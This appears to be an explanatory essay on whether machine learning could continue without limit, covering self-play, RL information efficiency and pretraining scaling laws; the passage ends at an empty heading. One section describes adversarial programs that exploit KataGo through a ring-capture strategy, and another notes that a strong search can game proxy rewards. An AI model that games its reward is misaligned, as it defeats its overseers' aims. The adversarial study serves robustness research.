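# Could a superintelligent system go on learning without end? The physical, computational and data limits on machine learning

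## What it would mean to learn without end, and who says machines could

In machine learning, a program gets better at a task by taking in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote beforehand. These programs play chess, forecast the weather and write software. They have improved quickly, and researchers disagree about whether the improvement must end. Some expect systems that go on learning for as long as they run. Others expect physics, mathematics and the supply of data either to set a level that no machine will pass or to make further gains require more and more resources.

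David Silver, who left the AI company Google DeepMind in January 2026, belongs to the first camp. His new London company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) attributes this phrase to a person familiar with Silver's thinking. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, on virtually all cognitive tasks. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round in Europe to date, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. The investment reflects investors' hopes and isn't evidence about whether a machine can learn without end.

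### Bits, compute and training

Learning means taking in information that changes a system so that it predicts or acts better. Engineers measure information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers, and twenty such answers can pick out one item from about a million.

Bits can also measure how well a learner predicts. Suppose a program predicts the tosses of a bent coin and gives probability *p* to the side that comes up. Its loss on that toss is −log₂ *p* bits, which is 0 if it was certain and right, 1 if it gave that side a probability of a half, and 3 if it gave it an eighth. Researchers grade language models in much the same way, by their average loss on the next piece of text. If the coin falls heads 70% of the time, a program that doesn't know this at first will soon learn it, and its average loss will settle towards 0.88 bits a toss. No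 program can do better than that on average, however many tosses it learns from, because the remaining loss comes from the coin's own randomness.

Researchers also measure compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a system uses. A FLOP is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that researchers talk in orders of magnitude, which are factors of ten (three orders of magnitude make a thousandfold). Because better software gets more out of the same machines, they also use effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, estimates that effective compute grows by about one order of magnitude a year. It multiplies three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms.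 The product is 11.25, which the study rounds down to ten. Each factor is uncertain, so the product is even more uncertain.

Most current systems do not learn while they are being used. During training, software adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, a web of simple calculating units, to reduce the loss. Those numbers normally stay fixed when the system is in use. A language model's first and largest training stage is pretraining, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, nearly all of it written by people. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The system tries something, receives a reward (a number for how well the attempt went) and becomes more likely to do what led to higher rewards. Silver made his name with reinforcement learning, and his argument for endless learning depends on it.

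### The argument from experience

Silver and Richard Sutton, who helped to pioneer reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data limits a learner in two ways. First, a model that imitates people can become about as competent as they are, but the text it learns from doesn't contain theorems that nobody has written yet, and useful text is running out. Second, developers often reward a language model when a human judge likes its answer, and a judge can't reward a plan whose merit he fails to see. Silver and Sutton call the result an "impenetrable ceiling".

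Their remedy is data that improves as the learner does. They think a strong system will soon outgrow any fixed method of generating synthetic data. A system that acts and observes the consequences keeps getting new data, because as it becomes more capable it reaches new situations it can learn from. Their best example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for formal mathematics, which started from around a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with software that checks proofs.

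Silver and Sutton want to extend this from mathematics to the real world. An agent (their word for a system that acts) would have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas today's chatbots carry little or nothing from one conversation to the next. It would act through instruments and software as well as text. Its reward would come from measured results, such as sleep and resting heart rate for a health adviser, exam marks for a language tutor, or tensile strength for a program searching for new materials. It would plan in whatever internal language worked best, human or otherwise.

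AlphaProof is a favorable example, though, because a proof checker gives an exact verdict quickly and as often as needed. Heart rate is only a rough measure of health, and people take months to get fit. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from simulators with precise rewards to open-ended reality, and that drug trials will take time however clever the designer is. They suggest that this delay may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

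The argument also doesn't show that learning could be endless. If it is right, human data sets a ceiling, but there may well be another ceiling above that one. Silver and Sutton come closest to denying this when they say that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, showed "potentially unlimited scalability", but the word "potentially" leaves open whether there is a limit.

Researchers also disagree about how much human data to discard. Ineffable seems to want to discard all of it. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that skips pretraining and learns everything from its own experience, starting with basic motor skills. They write for Sequoia Capital, which co-led the funding round, so this is a backer's description. Recent results make discarding all human data look unnecessary. Genewein and colleagues list what AI systems had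 produced by 2026, including OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in a form that software can check. If that work holds up, systems built on human text have already gone beyond it in places. This weakens the case for starting from nothing, but not the case for learning from experience, since language models also learn from reward.

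Sutton has another reason for thinking that learning must go on, the Big World Hypothesis, which he and Khurram Javed proposed in 2024. It doesn't depend on text running out. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the hypothesis as saying that the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and so looks ever-changing to it. Anything the agent knows is an approximation that goes out of date. Sutton and Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that update themselves continuously, as Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models before starting his own company, has a similar view. In remarks summarised by The Decoder, an AI news site, he points out that humans have no separate learning mode, and he regards continuous learning as one of the last missing pieces.

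### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea that machines might surpass people is much older than these companies. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

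Most later talk of runaway progress comes from this idea of a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. But Good concluded that machines would far surpass human intelligence, not that they would improve forever. A series of machines, each better than the last, can approach a fixed level without reaching it. If the first redesign adds half a point, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, every machine beats its predecessor, but the total gain stays below one point.

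### What a superintelligence could not do

Genewein and colleagues describe a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. Even this system, they write, would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they list six kinds of limit on it.

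The most familiar limits come from physics. No signal can travel faster than light, erasing information takes energy, and there are bounds on how fast matter can compute and on how much information fits into a finite space with finite energy. Time is another limit, because an experiment that nobody can simulate well enough, such as one on a living body or an economy, can only run as fast as the real process. Building things also takes time and resources, and some logically possible arrangements of matter cannot be made with finite space and energy.

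A learner is also limited in what it can predict and control, because its measurements have finite precision and its knowledge has gaps. According to complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem needs, the hardest cases of some tasks are beyond any practical machine. The last limits come from logic. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some statements undecided. Turing proved that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever halt.

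Genewein and colleagues still think AI is unlikely to stop near human level, at least for large groups of AI systems working together, because digital systems have advantages that grow with compute. Operators can speed a program up, enlarge its working memory, and copy it along with everything it has learned, which a surgeon can't do with thirty years of practice. In their view, how far machines get will depend on diminishing returns (each equal gain takes more resources than the last) or a hard limit on effective compute.

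The list is sound, but it gives hardly any idea of how high the limits are. Genewein and colleagues concede that nobody can easily tell from it whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. Many of the complexity results concern worst cases, and approximate answers often take far less computation. Finding out how high the limits are means working through the numbers for each one.

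### Three meanings of "endless"

Much of this disagreement comes from the word itself, which covers three separate claims. One is that improvement never stops. Another is that it has no ceiling, so the learner eventually passes every level. The third is that it never slows down. Three simple curves show how these claims differ, with *t* for time and the height of the curve for skill (the logarithm is to base ten).

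| *t* | 1 − 1/*t* | log *t* | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 2 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 6 | 1,000,000 |

The curve 1 − 1/*t* keeps rising but never reaches 1. The program that predicts the bent coin improves in the same way. After *t* tosses, its loss is roughly 0.7/*t* above the unavoidable 0.88 bits, so it is still improving after a million tosses, though by amounts too small to notice.

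The curve log *t* has no ceiling, but it rises more and more slowly. Suppose a program tries designs at random and keeps the best, and designs become ten times rarer with each extra point of quality. After *t* tries, its best design scores about log *t*. Reaching six points takes about a million tries, and reaching the seventh takes about nine million more.

Only the straight line satisfies all three claims. A system that memorises one new random digit every second follows that line, provided its memory grows to match, so a system can learn steadily without learning anything impressive.

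Each claim is stronger than the one before. A learner that never slows must eventually pass every level, and a learner that passes every level can't stop for good. The first two curves show that a learner can keep learning forever without passing every level, and that it can pass every level even while slowing down.

The pace of learning also depends on what *t* measures. If *t* is compute rather than years, and compute grows tenfold a year, as effective compute roughly has, then log *t* rises by one point every year. That yearly pace stays steady only as long as the tenfold growth lasts, and each point takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Growth in compute doesn't remove a real ceiling. With the same growth, 1 − 1/*t* rises to 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 but stays below 1.

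Silver and Sutton argue for improvement that never stops and hint that it has no ceiling, but they come close to admitting that it may slow when they describe a natural brake on it. Genewein and colleagues hold that ceilings exist, probably far above human ability. They say they don't know whether improvement will slow, because they can't tell whether new capabilities will grow in proportion to effective compute or by a fixed amount each time it doubles.

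The Big World Hypothesis fits none of the three meanings neatly, because a system could learn without end and hardly improve. A program that forecasts prices, for example, has to keep relearning as markets change, and after fifty years of constant updating its forecasts may be no better than in the first year.

Nine cases test these claims. The first three are existing learning systems: programs that learn from reward, language models that learn from a finite stock of text, and neural networks that must keep learning after training. The next five are limits that would constrain any learner, from the mathematics of an ideal learner to the physics of computers. The last is Good's loop, in which AI does AI research.

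## Game-playing programs and language models that learn from reward

Silver and Sutton's hint that learning has no ceiling is based on DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero used one method to learn chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), each in less than a day and a half. It started from random moves and was given only the rules. Language models now learn from reward too, mostly by attempting mathematics and programming problems that software can mark.

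### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and gives every legal move a probability, which serves as a first guess at what is worth playing. It also gives the expected result as a number between −1 and 1, where −1 means a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win. Both outputs are useless at the start of training because the numbers inside the network are random.

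Before each move, the search runs 800 simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and plays forward along one line of moves. At each step it favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When it reaches a position new to the search, the network estimates the result from there, and the program includes that estimate in the running average for every move along the way. After 800 simulations, the program counts how many went through each possible first move, and these counts give it a second set of move probabilities. Suppose the network initially gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 5%. If the sacrifice keeps leading to winning positions in the simulations, 600 of the 800 may go through it, raising its probability to 75%.

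The program picks its move in proportion to the counts, does the same for the other side, and carries on until the game ends. Every position from the game then serves as a training example. Training pulls the network's first guess towards the probabilities that came out of the search, and its expected result towards the actual result. In symbols, training lowers

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

where *z* is the actual result and *v* the expected one, *p* is the network's probability for a move and π the search's, and the sum runs over the legal moves. (A further small term keeps the network's internal numbers from growing too large.) The better network improves the next search, and the better search gives the network something better to copy.

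AlphaZero needs no human games because its search finds better moves than its first guesses, as a human teacher would, and the rules determine who won. It plays against a copy of itself, so the two sides are always about equally strong and it never faces an opponent that it has no chance of beating. Random noise in the first guesses makes it try moves that it would otherwise ignore.

In 2017 DeepMind ran this loop with a program called AlphaZero on 5,000 of Google's AI chips, with another 64 to train the network. In nine hours AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself. After four hours it had overtaken Stockfish, winner of the 2016 computer championship, although Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000. The finished program then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. That score is equivalent to a lead of about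 100 points on Elo, the rating scale that chess players use. So AlphaZero went from random moves to the level of the best chess software in four hours, then gained roughly 100 points in the next five. The comparison is loose, because the match allowed more time per move than the rating games did, and because the many draws in top-level chess shrink rating gaps.

*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one approach could be both general and strong. Only the method is general, though. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that plays chess cannot play Go.

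### Where the learning stops

In a finite game without luck or hidden information, every position is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play. A player whose moves always preserve that result can't do any better against a perfect opponent. If a program reaches that standard, its search can't find better moves to train its network on, so the program stops learning.

For checkers, people know where that end is. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A superintelligence would therefore draw against someone following their proof. Chess has about 10⁴⁷ positions, according to *Learning to Play*, and nobody has solved it, so nobody knows how far today's best programs are from perfect play.

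Researchers need a smaller game to watch a learner reach its ceiling. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. An older program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so he could measure how far each network fell short of perfect play.

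On every board the best results followed the same curve. With very little compute, the networks played no better than chance. Strength then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, until it levelled off at perfect play. While strength was still rising, a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Jones points out that a very crude model gives the same odds. In this model, each player draws one random number for each unit of compute it has, and the highest number wins.

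Jones also made the game harder by enlarging the board. Each extra row and column widened the gap between random and perfect play by 500 points and multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. The 9 × 9 board took a little under three hours on one gaming graphics card. If the factor of seven held for ten more steps, which is a long extrapolation, a 19 × 19 board would take the same card nearly a hundred thousand years. Limited compute can therefore keep programs from ever getting near perfect play, even though it is a definite ceiling.

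In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate parts of the board. They trained about two thousand programs and rated them on a scale where a program twice as strong as its opponent scores twice as many points. In both games, strength grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.55, so ten times the compute made a program about 3.5 times as strong. In Connect Four, the trend held until the programs came within ten Elo points of a perfect solver.

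Elo is 400 times the logarithm of this measure of strength, so whether returns appear to diminish depends on the scale. For Hex the exponent is about 1.3, so strength grows faster than compute. On the Elo scale, the same results show a fixed gain for every tenfold increase in compute, which is a standard example of diminishing returns. Both scales are valid, and the ceiling appears on both.

A program can also stop improving before it reaches perfect play. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained players for checkers and for Oware, a game in which players move seeds around a board. Larger networks did better up to a certain size, then worse. The Oware players hadn't reached perfect play, since others trained with different settings achieved higher ratings. In both games, many lines of play lead to a fairly small set of endings, so endgame positions appear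 unusually often in training. Neumann and Gros found evidence that the larger networks got better at these positions and worse at early ones, which matter more. A plateau therefore doesn't prove that a learner has reached the best possible performance on its task, because the limit may come from how it was trained.

### Superhuman players with holes in their game

The Go program KataGo is an example of a stranger way that learning can stall. It trains by self-play, much as AlphaZero does, and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the compute that went into KataGo itself. The second program learned to exploit that one opponent and won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

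The adversary beat KataGo even though amateurs can easily beat the adversary. Its main strategy is to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring, a danger that KataGo doesn't detect until it is too late. The adversary still won 72% of its games when KataGo ran ten million simulations before every move. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without computer help.

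Mathematicians have proved that idealised forms of self-play settle on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But two copies of KataGo rarely create these ring-shaped positions when they play each other, so the real program gets little practice at them. Silver and Sutton argue that a learner's experience improves as the learner does, but KataGo's experience improved only for the kinds of position that it reached in self-play.

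KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the training games from positions of this kind. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others. The retrained KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary, but it lost 91% of its games to a new one that exploited a situation in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. More search helped KataGo against that trick. Another new adversary used the original tactic of capturing rings and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations a move.

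Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds of their own training, in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to defend against them. The final KataGo beat nearly every attacker it had already met. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, still won 81% of its games when KataGo ran 512 simulations a move. For the third defence, they built a professional-level player around a different type of neural network, and it was also vulnerable to ring attacks. They now suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because an opponent that plays the same way doesn't exploit mistakes both sides make.

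The defences did make attacks harder, particularly when KataGo had time to search. Nine rounds were not enough, though perhaps a hundred would be. But Go, with its fixed rules and narrow choice of moves, is about as favourable a setting as there is, and KataGo's training still left a gap that a beginner can learn to avoid in an afternoon and that an average rating does not reveal.

### One bit per attempt

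To train a language model by reward, developers usually give it problems with known answers. The model writes a long chain of reasoning and then an answer, which software marks right or wrong.

A right-or-wrong mark carries very little information. An outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, the same measure that gave the loss on a coin toss. If the model solves a problem half the time, then a pass and a fail are equally surprising and each carries one bit. Now suppose it succeeds 1% of the time. A pass carries 6.6 bits but comes only once in a hundred attempts. A fail carries just 0.0145 bits, since everybody expected it. The average is

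0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits.

A hundred attempts yield 100 bits on the first problem and 8 on the second. An attempt yields at most one bit, whatever the success rate.

| Success rate | Average bits per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts all get the same mark |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.003% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 98% |

The last column matters because many developers have the model try each problem several times, often 16, and then reinforce the attempts that did better than the group's average. When all 16 get the same mark, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is always the case for problems the model always solves. At a success rate of 1%, all 16 attempts fail 85% of the time.

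In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information language models get from reinforcement learning and from pretraining. In pretraining, the model learns from every token (a word or part of a word). Ord estimates that each token provides at most 16 bits of information early on and about 3 later, once the model can predict most of the text. In reinforcement learning, the model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single score. For long tasks, such as software engineering that would take a person an hour or two, he guesses that it writes a million or more. He concludes that reinforcement learning on such tasks provides roughly a millionth as much information for the same compute.

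Ord himself lists several reasons for caution. The figures are upper limits, so a model may absorb less from either source. Developers can also give partial credit. And bits differ in value, since it is nearly always useful to know whether a plan worked but rarely useful to know the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website.

AlphaZero reached superhuman chess after 44 million games of training. A win, draw or loss carries at most 1.6 bits, so the results of those games held less than nine megabytes of information. The rules of chess already determine the value of every position, so AlphaZero lacked only the computation to work those values out. Its search did some of that computation at every move, which helped correct its play. A language model that learns from a single score at the end of a long chain of reasoning gets no such correction along the way.

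Ord's explanation, which he presents as a hypothesis, is that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a narrow skill but adds little breadth. DeepMind's early programs for Atari video games became superhuman at single games, but training on one game usually interfered with learning another. Pretraining, by contrast, taught models about thousands of subjects their developers never had in mind. He expects further gains from reinforcement learning to appear mainly on the tasks that companies choose to train on.

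Ord also tried to measure the returns in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* He used OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models to compare spending compute on more reinforcement learning with spending it on letting the finished model reason for longer when someone uses it. He found that matching the gain from 100 times more reasoning typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last, and in an online version, *How well does RL scale*, Ord estimates that a comparable step through reinforcement learning would take about a million times more. Even if effective compute grows tenfold every year and all the growth goes into reinforcement learning, one such step would take six years.

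Low information per unit of compute can't by itself explain such poor returns. If reinforcement learning needed a million times as much compute as pretraining for every gain, large or small, its curve against the logarithm of compute would be further to the right but just as steep. For the curve to be shallower, the information per unit of compute has to keep falling during training. This may well happen, because models tend to write longer chains as they improve. The evidence for the slope is also slim. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) replied that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

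### An S-shaped curve

The best public measurements come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) on training language models by reward, including 100,000 on a single run. Most experiments used a model with 8 billion adjustable numbers and a collection of 53,000 mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training and tested the model on them, giving it 16 attempts at each.

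The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve. It rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Their formula for the success rate *R* after an amount of compute *C* is

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

where *R*₀ is the success rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C*mid is the compute that delivers half of the total gain, and *B* sets how steep the middle is. In one comparison *B* came out at about 2 for their preferred training recipe. With *B* equal to 2, twice *C*mid delivers 80% of the possible gain, four times delivers 94%, and ten times delivers 99%. All the compute in the world would add only the last 1%.

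The fitted ceiling for the preferred recipe was 0.61, meaning that the model would never average more than 61% on the test, however long it trained. Repeat runs gave a margin of about 0.02 either way. When Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the 100,000-hour run, it closely predicted the second half.

That ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one training recipe, and each of these can change. In an early version of the recipe, computing the network's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer chains of reasoning also raised it. A much larger model had a far higher ceiling and overtook the small one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Many other adjustments only changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

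The flattening may be partly due to the fixed set of training problems. In these experiments, more compute meant going over the same 52,000 problems again. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped a problem once the model got it right at least 90% of the time, because the model had almost nothing left to learn from it. As the model improved, its supply of useful problems shrank. AlphaZero didn't have this limitation because its opponent improved whenever it did.

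The S-shape may not be the right one. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares it with a simpler formula in which the success rate rises by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in compute, and both fit the measurements almost perfectly. The simpler formula must fail eventually, because a success rate can't pass 100%, but it sets no limit below that, whereas the S-shape levels off at 61%. The two look alike over the range that most researchers can test, because the S flattens only late in training, at budgets that few can afford. Predictions in mathematics are reliable only up to about twice the compute used for the fit.

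### New abilities, or old ones made reliable

A model's success rate can rise because it does more often what it could already do occasionally, without learning to do anything new. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is most of what reinforcement learning achieves. They compared base language models with the same models after reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if any of a set number of attempts succeeded. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts was large enough.

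A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises the 1% to 60% is very useful, but it adds hardly anything by Yue's measure. If the training also makes the model's attempts more alike, the model will no longer solve some problems that the base model occasionally solved.

Another 2025 project, ProRL, came to the opposite conclusion. According to Khatri and colleagues, its developers trained a small model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and found that it had learned solution strategies the base model didn't have. The model had only 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, so it may have had a lot of room to improve.

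Both findings can be right. Reward strengthens only what a model tries. If a model has a one in a billion chance of solving a problem, no practical number of attempts will include a success for training to reinforce. But practice on easier problems may raise that chance to one in a hundred, and reward can raise it further. Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model would then depend on whether the training includes enough intermediate steps. AlphaZero started from random play and went further beyond its starting point than any language model has, because self-play creates these steps automatically.

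The new mathematics that Genewein and colleagues list is evidence against the strongest reading of Yue's result, since it is hard to believe that a base model would find those proofs just by making enough attempts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the proofs came from whole systems and nobody has isolated what reinforcement learning contributed.

### From games to the world

Silver extrapolates from AlphaZero to a learner that discovers knowledge in general. But the rules of the game gave AlphaZero a perfect model of its world before its first game. Its search could use them to compute, exactly and immediately, what the board would look like after any given move. A program that used search to plan a company's next five years would first need a model of customers and competitors, and it would favor plans that looked good only because of mistakes in that model.

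AlphaZero could also start again at any time using almost no resources, and it played more than 1,300 chess games a second. The health adviser that Silver and Sutton imagine would collect results far more slowly. If each piece of advice takes three months to show an effect, and a million people follow the adviser at once, collecting 44 million results takes 11 years. No one can return a person to an earlier state to see what different advice would have done. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that practice needs a simulator that can replay a situation, and that most real skills lack one.

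A game's score also measures exactly what the player wants to achieve, whereas a resting heart rate is only an indirect measure of health. This difference matters more as the learner gets stronger, because a powerful search is good at finding ways to get a high score without a good result.

There is good reason to expect that learning from reward will go far past human ability where people can build a fast simulator and a reliable judge, as they can in formal mathematics and much of programming. AlphaZero's success is little evidence about fields where people can build neither. A capable agent might learn its own model of the world and use that as the simulator, as Silver and Sutton might answer, but the model would be only as good as the slow, real experience it was learned from.

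### Tasks without end

Some researchers accept that a learner will eventually exhaust any single game or set of problems, and conclude that it should never be confined to one. In 2024 Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind argued that a superhuman AI will need open-ended learning, in which the system keeps producing things that an observer finds both new and learnable. A fixed set of exercises doesn't qualify, because it eventually stops being new. Neither does a stream of random digits, which is unlearnable because studying the earlier digits doesn't help predict the next.

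One way to build such a system is to generate tasks automatically and keep them at the edge of what the learner can do. Keeping the success rate near 50% keeps the information in each mark near its maximum, as an evenly matched opponent does. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that chooses the environment and the other player together, so that the learner meets difficult combinations of the two. A companion method, MADRID, searches for a variety of situations in which an already trained player makes mistakes. Such methods target the weakness that Wang and colleagues exploited, because they put a program in situations it would never reach by playing against itself.

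Jones's results for Hex give a rough idea of how much a program could gain from an endless supply of harder tasks. Suppose it moves to a larger board each time it masters the last one. Each step widens the gap between random and perfect play by about 500 Elo points, so there is no final ceiling, but each step also takes seven times as much compute. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the program would master slightly more than one new board size a year. If compute stopped growing, progress would again follow the curve log *t* and soon become very slow. This estimate assumes that Jones's trend continues far beyond the boards he tested.

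The program would also learn only Hex. A task generator can produce only the kinds of task that its designers, or the model inside it, can express, and an unlimited number of tasks can still cover a narrow subject. Mathematics is a much richer source, because there is always another statement to prove and a proof checker can mark every attempt. Genewein and colleagues think that data from simulations and from acting in the real world may let developers overcome a shortage of good training data fairly smoothly. That seems plausible for subjects where software can mark the work. For a new drug or a new law, a machine can write as many tasks as anyone wants, but marking each attempt still requires trying the drug on patients or the law in a country.

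## Language models that learn from a finite stock of text

In pretraining, a language model reads part of a page and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Nobody has to grade its predictions, because the page contains the answer. This makes human text by far the easiest thing to learn from in bulk. But companies add computers faster than people add text, so how good a model can become through pretraining depends on how much it gains from each extra token and on how many tokens there are.

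### What the loss is made of

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured the gain. They trained more than 400 language models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The models had from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a network. A formula with three terms described the losses that the models ended up with:

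*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

Here *L* is the average loss per token, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that the team fitted to its results.

The first term, *E*, is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The next word is nearly certain after "the capital of France is", but many words could follow "she opened the letter and", and no amount of learning will reveal which one the writer picked. Hoffmann and colleagues call *E* the entropy of natural text, and it corresponds to the bent coin's 0.88 bits a toss.

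The second term is the error from using too small a model, because a network with few parameters can't represent all the patterns in language. The third is the error from training on too little text, because even a huge network can't learn a pattern that hardly appears in its training text. Both terms shrink towards zero as *N* and *D* grow, but never reach it.

The original constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) noted that the published margins of error were far too narrow. Margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The team worked out the size, compute and loss of 240 runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early.

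| | *E* | *A* | *a* | *B* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit (2022) | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Corrected fit (2024) | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2,085.4 | 0.37 |

These losses are measured in nats per token (*Practical Scaling Laws*, 2026). A nat is 1.44 bits, because it uses the natural logarithm where a bit uses base two. Guessing at random among the 32,000 tokens in DeepMind's vocabulary would give a loss of 10.4 nats.

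The exponent *b* determines how quickly the returns on text diminish. Halving the data term takes 2^(1/*b*) times as much text. That multiple is 11.4 with the original exponent (0.2849 before rounding) and 6.7, give or take about 0.7, with the corrected exponent (0.3658). Each further halving takes the same multiple, so by the corrected fit two halvings take 44 times as much text and three take nearly 300 times as much.

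The next table applies both fits to three well-known training sets and to an amount of text close to all that is publicly available and useful. The sizes of the training sets come from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

| Training tokens | Data term, original fit | Data term, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 trillion (OpenAI's GPT-3) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 1.4 trillion (DeepMind's Chinchilla) | 0.14 | 0.075 |
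| 15 trillion (Meta's Llama 3) | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 400 trillion | 0.03 | 0.01 |

These numbers are only a rough guide, since the models used different text and split it into tokens differently, and the last two rows lie far beyond the range of the experiments. Still, they show that little is left to gain on this measure. The corrected fit gives a loss of 1.97 nats for Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions. The floor is 1.82 nats, so unlimited text and an unlimited model could reduce Chinchilla's loss by only 8%.

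Measured by loss, pretraining resembles the curve 1 − 1/*t*, though its limit is uncertain. The two estimates of that limit, *E*, differ by 0.12 nats, which is more than Chinchilla could gain from unlimited text according to the corrected fit. Researchers estimate the limit by extrapolating a curve beyond their data, whereas perfect play in Connect Four can be worked out from the rules.

### Why rare facts set the pace

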